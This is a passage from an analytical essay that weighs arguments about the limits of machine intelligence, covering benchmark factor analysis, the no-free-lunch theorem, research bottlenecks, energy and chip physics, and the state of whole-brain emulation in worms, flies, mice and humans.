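If intelligence were a bundle of unrelated abilities, a model's score on one test would be little help in predicting its scores on the others. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto examined this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They gathered the scores of dozens of publicly available language models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common-sense reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

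The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmark scores, and it accounted for about 80% of the variance. The second mainly separated models that were unusually good or bad at mathematics and code. The first three together accounted for about 97%. Within a family of similar models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

If eight tests all had the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the variance would be (1 + 7*r*)/8, so a share of 80% would mean a correlation of about 0.77. Models that do well on one test would then usually do well on the others. In batteries of tests given to people, the corresponding factor, which psychologists call *g*, usually accounts for a little under half of the variance.

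Alexander overstates the result when he says that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance on *any* benchmark. The 80% figure is for the whole set of benchmarks, and the factor can explain much less of the variance on an individual one. He adds that psychologists have found common factors in the abilities of rats and primates, and he suggests that a model's intelligence depends on its size and training data much as an animal's depends on its number of neurons. He calls this last idea speculative and doesn't rely on it for his argument.

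Pinker had answered this kind of evidence in 2022, when he debated the future of language models with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalls that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and he by its abilities. In a passage quoted in Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences between people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. He compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines often have better suspensions and sound systems too, but nobody can learn from this how engines work or extrapolate the rating to a "supervehicle".

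Pinker is right that a correlation between abilities doesn't prove that a single ability underlies them, because a common cause can also produce a common factor. Expensive cars are better in most respects because their makers spent more on every part, and some large language models may be better than others at most things because their developers spent more on computing power and data. The size of the common factor also depends on how varied the sample is. Among children aged four to eighteen, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size would share a large factor, age, but that factor would mostly vanish among eighteen-year-olds. Ruan and colleagues included both weak and strong models, which tends to make the first component larger.

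The factor also can't show how far the trend continues, and it covers only what the benchmarks measure. If models improve together at mathematics, trivia and code but stay bad at something nobody tests, the 80% figure will not change. The factor doesn't put people and models on one scale either, because a model with a human's average score may have very different strengths.

The result does undermine the idea that a model must get worse at one thing to get better at another. That is enough for Alexander's argument. If more computing power and data have improved most abilities together, whatever the reason, developers can use more of both without first settling what intelligence is.

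### Trade-offs and the human optimum

Kelly also argues that engineers can't optimise every dimension of a design at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. If true, this would put the ceiling on intelligence near the human level. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed this into an argument from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Hoel pictures mental abilities as sliders, mostly connected so that raising one lowers another. He points to savants, who are brilliant at one thing and impaired at others, and he thinks human minds balance these abilities well.

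François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, cited the same theorem in his 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied at length on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), which he co-founded. He used coin flips to show why the theorem matters little in practice.

Someone who knows nothing about a coin can use a rule that Laplace made famous. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

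(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips, and it would do equally well on a second coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A predictor that always predicts 73% does slightly better on the first coin but terribly on the second, so Laplace's rule is more general. A human is more general still, because a person who sees heads and tails alternate notices the pattern, while Laplace's rule stays at about one half.

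The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't conflict with this ordering. The theorem averages performance over every possible sequence, and nearly all of these have no pattern. In a world without patterns, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. The actual world has regularities, so a method that exploits them can do better on most real problems than one that doesn't. Guerzhoy made much the same point about inductive bias.

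Human abilities also don't fit Kelly's picture of sliders that trade off against each other. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* points out that people's mental abilities mostly rise and fall together, and that some savants have no notable impairment. Both facts would be hard to explain if the trade-offs were built into thinking itself. Even where a trade-off exists, Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow, because engineers can combine specialized systems into one that chooses between them. Under Bostrom's definition, the combined system would be one superintelligence if it worked as a single intellect.

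The essay goes on to list reasons why human brains stopped where they did:

- Thinking uses a lot of energy, which an animal has to find as food.
- A baby's head has to fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright.
- Smaller neurons would allow denser wiring, but cortical neurons are already near the size at which ion channels opening at random would make them misfire.
- Signals travel slowly along nerve fibres, so a much larger brain would have trouble reacting in time.
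- Evolution selected people for reproducing in social groups, and being likeable can be worth more there than being right.

None of these limits applies to a computer. Computers have their own limits, and the essay concedes that brains still had large advantages from doing so much in parallel and that matching their efficiency might take decades. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the limits set by birth canals and ion channels matched those set by silicon.

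In a few fields, people can check how close they had come to the best possible performance. Go players had studied their game for over two thousand years when DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in 2017 without any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won all one hundred games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Human players had evidently not been close to the best possible play. One board game can't establish that the same is true of science or politics, but it shows that long and intense human effort doesn't guarantee near-optimal performance.

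### Bottlenecks outside the mind

Most of Chollet's essay is about a different limit. He thinks intelligence is part of a larger system that includes the body, the environment and culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt achieves little in a factory. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. He points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve all its great problems. It takes a civilisation to build an advanced AI, and he expects no single AI to be able to build a better one by itself.

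Yudkowsky's standard test for such arguments is to ask why they don't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is also part of a larger system, and the cleverest chimpanzee achieves little more than the others, but neither fact shows that no primate could reach the Moon. He thinks variation among people is a poor guide for the same reason. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. In Yudkowsky's words, people are all "the same make and model of car", so we can learn little about other designs by comparing them.

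The test shows that conclusions about human geniuses don't necessarily hold for all possible minds, but it is weaker evidence that a better brain brings quick results. People with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without writing, so much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from what people accumulated and passed on. Chollet can reasonably cite this history in his favor, but a machine trained on books, code and scientific papers starts with much of what people have written down.

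Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo Zero to argue that a machine may not need this inheritance. The example supports that claim less well than it counters the claim that human intelligence is optimal. A program that plays itself at Go can find out who won each game with very little computation, and the simulated game is identical to the real one. Nobody can simulate a new drug's effects in a patient that accurately. Pinker's remark that knowledge comes only from observation and experiment is persuasive in cases like this.

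In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the management scholar Gautam Mukunda accepts that AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, but attributes this to plentiful data, quick feedback and clear right answers. A cancer treatment, by contrast, has to be tested on living things in experiments that take years. Mukunda's historical example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The famous physicists at Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of its cost of nearly two billion dollars, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

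He also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that research gets harder. But engineers kept doubling the density over most of that period because companies hired more researchers. If AI systems could do the research, developers could run many more copies of them, until laboratories or factories became the constraint.

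Amdahl's law, which Mukunda notes that researchers at Anthropic have also applied to AI, gives a way to calculate the effect of such a constraint. If a fraction *p* of a project's time is thinking, and AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking takes half the time, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. By this formula, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if thinking takes up at least 90% of the time, which sounds implausible for drug trials. Amodei's prediction could still come true if better thinking also led to fewer rounds of experiments, by picking the right ones or running more of them at once. Mukunda allows that AI could improve the hit rate,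 but he doubts it can avoid the waiting.

If he is right, a machine could design better experiments than any biologist and write better proofs than any mathematician, yet still have to wait three years for the results of a trial. It would still satisfy Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Bottlenecks limit what a superintelligence could do in a given time, and therefore how fast an intelligence explosion could go, especially if AI research depends on slow experiments or new factories. They are not a reason to think that no such machine can exist, or that one would be harmless. Yudkowsky calls the second inference "bounded, therefore harmless", and objects that a supernova's heat is also finite but still dangerous.

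### Physics and energy

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let people run large models on modest hardware. In "Why AGI Will Not Happen" (December 2025), he complains that people discuss superintelligence as if computation were an abstract idea, when it takes place in physical chips. He goes further than Kelly or Pinker, since he rejects AGI too, although he defines it to include physical work such as a robot would do. His reasoning is roughly this:

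1. A chip has to move data to where it does the arithmetic. As arithmetic gets cheaper, moving the data takes up more and more of the cost.
2. Designers of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, have already used most of the large one-off improvements, such as arithmetic with fewer digits.
3. Equal steps of improvement in AI need exponentially growing resources.
4. Better chips will therefore soon stop paying for further steps, and developers have perhaps one or two more years of scaling left.
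5. An AI that tried to improve itself would face the same diminishing returns.

Dettmers's argument depends mostly on its third step. If each improvement took ten times as much computing power at the same price per unit, and the current one cost a billion dollars, the third from now would cost a trillion. That would be a real obstacle, but Dettmers has no measurement of how many improvements separate today's systems from the best humans, or the best humans from something far better. His argument could therefore show at most that progress will become expensive, and progress could still stop either below the human level or well above it.

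Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, replied the same month in "Yes, AGI Can Happen". He agrees that the limits are real but thinks developers are not close to them. Recent training runs used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and the models on the market had been trained on older chips and in smaller data centres than the ones companies were then building. Perfect use of the same chips would yield at most a fivefold gain, which is less than one of the tenfold steps in the example, so much of Fu's case depends on the larger data centres and newer chips. His reply is a good answer to the claim that scaling is nearly over but, like Dettmers, he does not say where the ceiling is.

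Physics sets a firm limit on the energy efficiency of conventional computing, but existing chips are far from it. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer derived that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of 2022, needs roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would be using over 200,000 times the minimum energy. Nobody knows how to build a practical computer near Landauer's bound, and engineering progress may well stall long before reaching it. But a claim that physics limits intelligence to near the human level would have to rest on some other law.

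Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan looked for the obstacle in the supply of electricity. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), they argue that a superintelligence on current kinds of hardware would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than a highly industrialised country has available. In simplified form, they multiply three quantities:

power needed = power of one brain × efficiency gap × number of brains

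A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The efficiency gap is how much more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work. Stiefel and Coggan include many brains because they think a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population, since science and technology are the work of whole societies.

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine equivalent to a thousand brains is 100 million times less energy-efficient than they are. It would need two trillion watts, about four times the average electricity consumption of the United States. With an efficiency gap of ten, it would need 200 kilowatts, which a small data centre could supply. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the efficiency gap, which Stiefel and Coggan base on computer simulations of brain tissue.

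A simulation of this kind calculates how electric charge moves through the membrane of each neuron for every fraction of a second. This is an extremely wasteful way to make a computer behave intelligently. Simulating all the neurons of a schoolchild multiplying 17 by 23 would take a supercomputer, but a pocket calculator can get the answer with a little power from a solar cell.

Language models don't simulate neurons in this sense, and they use far less energy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT query took about 0.3 watt-hours, as much as a human brain uses in 54 seconds. That figure leaves out the energy for training, and long tasks take much more than a typical query. Models also can't yet do everything a brain can. But for answering a question or drafting a letter, the gap is far smaller than a factor of 100 million, and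 a person may well use more energy than the machine.

Stiefel and Coggan limit their conclusion to current computer architectures and say that designs that imitate biology might avoid the problem. Their estimate is a serious objection to building a superintelligence by simulating brains in detail on today's chips. Any other method would need its own measurement of the efficiency gap.

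## How close neuroscience is to copying a brain

Nobody has copied a human brain, or even finished copying a worm's, although biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system since 1986. Someone who thinks the human brain is too hard to replicate can fairly cite both facts. How long they will remain true depends on three separate tasks, and neuroscientists are much further along with one than with the other two.

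### The three jobs

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid out a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the field was still largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since then. It keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

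The first step is to map the brain's structure, which researchers do after the animal dies. They fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. Finally, people correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can run through 50,000 images, so a program that lost the fibre once in 10,000 images would break it about five times.

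The second job is to record the brain's activity, which requires a living animal. In small animals, researchers often add a gene that makes neurons glow when they are active, and then film the brain. They usually film at one to thirty frames a second, which is too slow to show most individual nerve impulses. Electrodes detect every impulse, but from a few thousand neurons at most. The recordings help researchers set the quantities that the map doesn't determine, and later check whether the finished model behaves like the original.

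The third job is to build a model that runs. Each simulated neuron receives signals from the neurons connected to it and sends out its own. To produce behaviour, the model also needs a real or virtual body that supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

### Progress in five animals

The table shows where the three jobs stood in late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped | Recorded | Simulated |
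|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | The whole nervous system, with about ten maps from different individuals | About half the neurons at once | 136 neurons in a virtual body that crawls towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with proofreading unfinished | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Single circuits, such as the one that holds the eyes steady |
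| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole female brain, and the whole central nervous system of a male | The whole brain, but mostly too coarsely to separate neurons | The whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million neurons near the surface, twice a second | Parts of the cortex, including a column with 52,000 detailed neurons |
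| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Around 100 neurons at once from one probe during surgery | 86 billion simple neurons with largely guessed wiring |

Even the maps of cubic-millimetre brain samples are mostly unfinished. Proofreaders had checked only about 1,700 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in the mouse sample, and 104 of about 16,000 cells in the first release of the human sample.

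Mapping is easier to scale up than recording. A laboratory can spend years photographing a preserved brain or share the slices among many microscopes. The neurons in a living brain have to be recorded simultaneously, and light scatters so much in brain tissue that microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no foreseeable technology that could record all of a mouse's neurons fast enough. They expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible.

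Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to work out what most of its neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry. Researchers hope to learn how structure determines activity in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both, and then apply what they learn to maps of larger brains. Nobody knows whether rules learned from a fly would work for a human.

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

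A connectome records how many synapses, or signaling contacts, connect each pair of neurons. According to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), it leaves out, among other things, how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of each neuron. So ten synapses between two neurons might have a large effect or hardly any.

Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on neurons in worms with light and watched how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm's genome encodes over 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, which models of the worm still leave out. Electron microscopes show very little of this chemistry. Existing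 maps of the wiring also often miss gap junctions, which are only about two nanometres wide and connect neurons electrically.

A map can't show learning, because it captures the brain at a single moment. In a living brain, synapses can change within minutes, and branches of neurons grow or shrink over days and weeks. A copy without the rules for these changes might keep old memories but couldn't form new ones.

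Some of the missing detail may not matter. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections and still behave in much the same way. To learn which details they can ignore, researchers need to test working models, and they need more data to build them.

The worm is the sceptics' best example. It has about 300 neurons, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate it since 2011. In 2024, a different group presented BAAIWorm, the 136-neuron model in the table, which reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards a chemical but not the rest of its behaviour.

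Part of the reason is that researchers never had the other data they needed. They first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, and one of the larger sets of recordings covers only 16 minutes per worm. Quilee Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the worm's neural activity using recordings of 284 animals, and their predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues used the rate at which more data reduced the errors to calculate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A well-funded laboratory could collect these, although predicting activity would still fall short of emulating the worm. The long failure to emulate the worm is good evidence that wiring alone isn't enough, but much weaker evidence that nobody could succeed with the right data.

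Lincoln Cannon replied to Paul Allen and Mark Greaves that people can copy a brain without understanding it. People can map a brain without understanding it, but turning the map into a working model requires knowing how the brain's structure produces its activity. That is close to the kind of understanding that Allen and Greaves expected to come slowly.

### What a map would cost

Mapping has become much cheaper. In 2025 prices, the first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Software accounts for much of the drop. In an early fly project, people took an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct each neuron. At that rate, the fly's 140,000 neurons would have taken nearly 800 years of full-time work. Proofreading the finished map took 33 person-years.

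At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. At $1 per neuron, they would cost about $70 million and $86 billion. The lower price is only an illustration, but current estimates for the mouse range from near $1 per neuron to well above $100.

The high estimate comes from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites the report's figures for a whole mouse connectome: $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. The total is about $100–300 per neuron.

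The author of the essay, Maximilian Schons, led the work on the brain emulation report with Niccolò Zanichelli. He thinks that a mouse connectome could now take about five years and cost $100 million, or roughly $1.40 per neuron. He bases this on three advances:

- Expansion microscopy uses a swelling gel to enlarge brain tissue about twenty times, so that ordinary light microscopes can replace electron microscopes.
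- Protein barcodes, developed by the nonprofit E11 Bio, give neurons distinct colours, so that software can match two pieces of the same neuron even across a gap.
- PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, does much of the proofreading, at about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

A rough calculation shows that his figure is plausible. A mouse brain is about 450 cubic millimetres, or 450 billion cubic micrometres, so at PATHFINDER's speed a whole brain would take 6.7 million hours. If those are all hours of a proofreader's time, paid at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume, the bill is $67 million. Imaging looks manageable too. One team used expansion microscopy to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse tissue in six and a half hours with a standard microscope. At that speed, about 70 microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years.

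But nobody has used these methods together on anything close to a whole mouse brain. E11 Bio demonstrated its barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or 1/45,000 of the brain. Google's results come from a preprint and high-quality images, and the method may do worse on other data. The full report, which Schons co-wrote, cites a more cautious figure of over $1 billion for proofreading a mouse brain at current costs. His $100 million is best read as a target that engineers might reach if all three methods scale up.

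Estimating the cost for a human brain from a price per neuron is probably too optimistic. The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 2,700 times the volume, and microscopes have to photograph all of it. If costs rise in proportion to volume, Schons's $100 million for the mouse becomes $270 billion for a human, instead of about $120 billion. Imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, around an eighth of the world's projected digital storage for 2025, by one estimate. The best compression methods could reduce this to about 20 exabytes, which the largest technology companies could store.

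A rich country could pay for a project of this size if the cheaper methods worked, but the project would produce only a map. The other two jobs would still have to be done.

### What the fly models can do

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly's brain in *Nature*. It is the best evidence so far that a map can go a long way by itself. They used the connectome of a female fly, with over 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and gave every neuron the same simple rules. A simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives while its charge slowly leaks away, and it fires when the total crosses a threshold. When neuron *j* fires, it changes the charge of neuron *i* by an amount proportional to

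*W* × *A*ᵢⱼ

*A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, counted as positive if *j* excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. The researchers took these signs from earlier predictions of the chemical that each neuron releases. *W* is a single number that sets the strength of every synapse in the brain, and was the only quantity they had to fit. They chose it so that switching on the sugar-sensing neurons caused a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts to fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

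They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model, mostly in the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae, and compared the results with real flies. Some comparisons used recordings of neural activity. In others, the researchers silenced the same neurons genetically, or switched them on with light to see whether the fly performed the expected action. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct.

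The 91% score covers specific predictions about a few well-studied circuits, and the researchers had tuned the model on one of them. It doesn't measure how much of a fly's behaviour or brain activity the model reproduces. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple guess would do. If 80% of the tests had the same outcome, for example, predicting that outcome every time would score 80%.

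The model also leaves out gap junctions, learning and the body, and it treats dopamine as a simple excitatory signal rather than as something that changes how circuits work. Its neurons are silent until the researchers stimulate them, whereas a real fly's brain is always active. Still, one fitted number and a wiring diagram were enough to predict how particular neurons affect feeding, which suggests that people can learn something useful about a brain from a simplified model.

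Flies are a favourable case, however, because, as Mineault points out, their wiring varies little between individuals and determines much of what their circuits do. In a mammal's cortex, more depends on learning. A method that works for a fly's feeding reflex could therefore do badly on the parts of a human brain that people would most want to copy.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems presented a model of a fly brain connected to a virtual body. Shiu holds equity in the company, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). A virtual fly that moves realistically is not good evidence of a copied brain, because other researchers have produced lifelike walking and flight with trained artificial networks that contain no connectome. A better test would be to scramble the model's wiring and see whether the behaviour disappears.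 If the fly still walked, something other than the copied brain would be controlling it.

Later in 2026, videos spread online of virtual flies playing the video games *Beat Saber* and *Doom*, exploring *Minecraft* and steering a robot. The simulations used MaleCNS, a map of a male fly's central nervous system, which the Janelia research campus in Virginia released with technical help from Google. It covers about 166,000 neurons, including those in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Earlier maps of only the brain left out the neurons that drive the legs and wings, so MaleCNS makes it much easier to connect a simulated brain to a virtual body.

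Mineault, who welcomes the public interest, explains why these flies are not uploads. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't complete the loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it had overlearned a single track and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, people trained a flexible program on top of the connectome. Such a program can learn the game without the connectome, so a good score is weak evidence about the fly's wiring. Others used training to change the connectome's own connections, so the result is no longer a copy of the fly. Mineault considers a complete loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

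### Simulations the size of a human brain

Computers can already simulate networks with as many neurons as a human brain. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons using about 14,000 graphics processors. Asimov Press reports that the model ran at 1/120 of real time and simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which would have taken about ten hours.

The researchers had no wiring diagram, so they estimated the connections from brain scans. Each point in the scans was a cube three millimetres wide, which contains nearly two million neurons on average. The scans could show that two regions were probably connected but not which neurons connected them. The researchers also gave each simulated neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

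Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model's activity matched real brain scans fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But the team had adjusted the model to match such scans, and a scan averages over so many neurons that very different networks could produce the same image. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland had a similar problem with its much more detailed model of 4.2 million neurons in a rat's cortex. Its researchers inferred most of the connections from how close the neurons were to each other, and critics objected that the model was only statistically realistic.

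A group at the Jülich research centre in Germany is also working on simulations at the scale of the human brain. Such projects show that computing power is no longer the main obstacle, at least when the simulated neurons are simple. But a brain-sized network is not necessarily brain-like. A network with 86 billion neurons and guessed connections would not contain a particular person's memories.

### How far the objection holds

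If "too hard to replicate" means that nobody can copy a human brain now or in the next several years, the evidence strongly supports it. Researchers have mapped less than a millionth of a human brain, can't record its activity in enough detail to copy it, and haven't yet produced a complete emulation of any animal. People who work on emulation agree. Schons expects the first emulations of simple animals such as flies or fish larvae within years, but he thinks a human one is "likely in the next few decades". He is an enthusiast, so his estimates may well be too early.

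The evidence that brain emulation will never happen is much weaker. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, so slow progress so far doesn't show what a large, well-funded project could do. Mapping costs have fallen more than a hundredfold since the first worm connectome. Much of the recent improvement came from AI, so further progress in AI could bring emulation closer, even if AI development doesn't depend on it.

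The largest uncertainty is how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. If simple neurons like those in Shiu's model are enough, running a human brain in real time might take around 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second, which is demanding but plausible. If the copy had to follow individual molecules, no computer now in prospect could run it, because simulations at that level usually cover a few millionths of a second at most, even for a tiny piece of a cell. Most researchers expect the necessary level of detail to lie between these extremes, but nobody has shown where.

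Studying worms and flies is the cheapest way to test whether a brain can be copied. If researchers had a complete map of a worm, full recordings of its activity and measurements of its chemistry, and still couldn't build a model that behaved like the animal, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. If the model worked, the remaining obstacles to copying a human brain would be mostly scale, cost and the difficulty of inferring activity that nobody can record.

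## Whether AI needs to copy the brain

The difficulty of copying a brain matters for AI only if a machine has to copy one to be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith make this a premise of their argument, but people who raise the objection casually tend to leave it unsaid. They point to the brain's 86 billion neurons, or to the worm that nobody has managed to emulate, and conclude that intelligent machines must be far off. That doesn't follow if some easier design would work.

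### The existence argument

Human brains are physical objects, so at least one arrangement of matter can produce human intelligence. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a set of imagined conversations with past forecasters, says the problem "must be solvable in principle because human brains solve it". Chalmers gives a longer version of the argument, in which the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would behave intelligently.

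This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks no physical system except a living brain can be intelligent. To reject it, they more or less have to believe that something nonphysical helps produce human behaviour. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for this one, but he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

The argument also holds even if ordinary computers can't match human thought. Roger Penrose thinks that mathematicians do something no computer can do, but he attributes this ability to quantum processes in the brain. If he is right, engineers could in principle build a device that used the same processes. It wouldn't be an ordinary computer, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require one.

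The argument leaves open nearly everything a planner would want to know, including the date, the cost and whether people are clever enough to find the design. It also covers only one kind of system, so someone who believes that only a brain, or a near-perfect copy of one, could be intelligent can accept the whole argument.

Yudkowsky has an invented critic suggest that a computer might have to simulate the brain "neurotransmitter-by-neurotransmitter". He answers that copying a particular person might well require that much detail, but general intelligence would require it only if every one of those chemical flows did useful work that no simpler mechanism could do.

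Yudkowsky thinks it is extremely unlikely that AI needs to copy the brain, partly because neurons are so slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can do a thousand parallel operations one after another, but a thousand slow parts can't always speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. Some tasks should therefore take much less computation on a chip. He adds that evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence, which is recent compared with neurons. These are good reasons to think simpler designs exist, but they don't show that anyone will find one soon.

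### The argument from flight

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to aviation in 1976, writing that "birds, bats and insects clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it" (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom, 2012, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*). Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and engineers then achieved it without feathers, muscles or flapping.

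The Wright brothers steered their aircraft by twisting its wings, which they learned from watching birds twist theirs. But the decisive idea, which George Cayley proposed around 1800, was to use a fixed wing for lift and a separate device for thrust, whereas a bird uses its wings for both.

AI also borrows from biology in some ways and departs from it in others. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition in 2012, descend from a model based on the visual cortex of cats. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, draw much less on biology. Their designers wanted an architecture that suited chips doing many calculations in parallel. The usual way of training them, which works backwards through the network to adjust every connection, has no confirmed counterpart in the brain.

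The analogy with flight has limits, though. Flight is one ability with an obvious test, and the physics of lift is simple enough to study in a wind tunnel. Nobody knows whether intelligence has principles as compact as Cayley's. An aeroplane also can't do most of what a bird does, such as land on a twig, live on insects or reproduce, and no one has yet built a machine that equals a bird at everything. AGI is defined by breadth, so the history of flight is better evidence that machines will far exceed people at particular tasks than that one machine will soon match them at all tasks.

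Flight also shows that people can know something is possible and still have little idea when it will happen. Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

### The evolutionary argument and its selection effect

Chalmers also gives an argument that doesn't depend on emulation. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to build it too, and probably much faster. But in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He expected the main bottleneck to be software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

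He also listed ways to resist the argument, including the possibility that evolution needed enormous luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examine this possibility by contrasting two hypotheses. Under one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life reach that level. Under the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does.

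We can't tell from our existence alone whether evolution produces intelligence easily or only by extraordinary luck. On either hypothesis, anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is called an observation selection effect.

Shulman and Bostrom find that convergent evolution, where the same ability evolves separately in different lineages, provides some evidence that the selection effect doesn't bias. Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they needn't find it in other lineages. On Earth, it evolved in several others. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and one named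 Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable in intelligence to non-human great apes.

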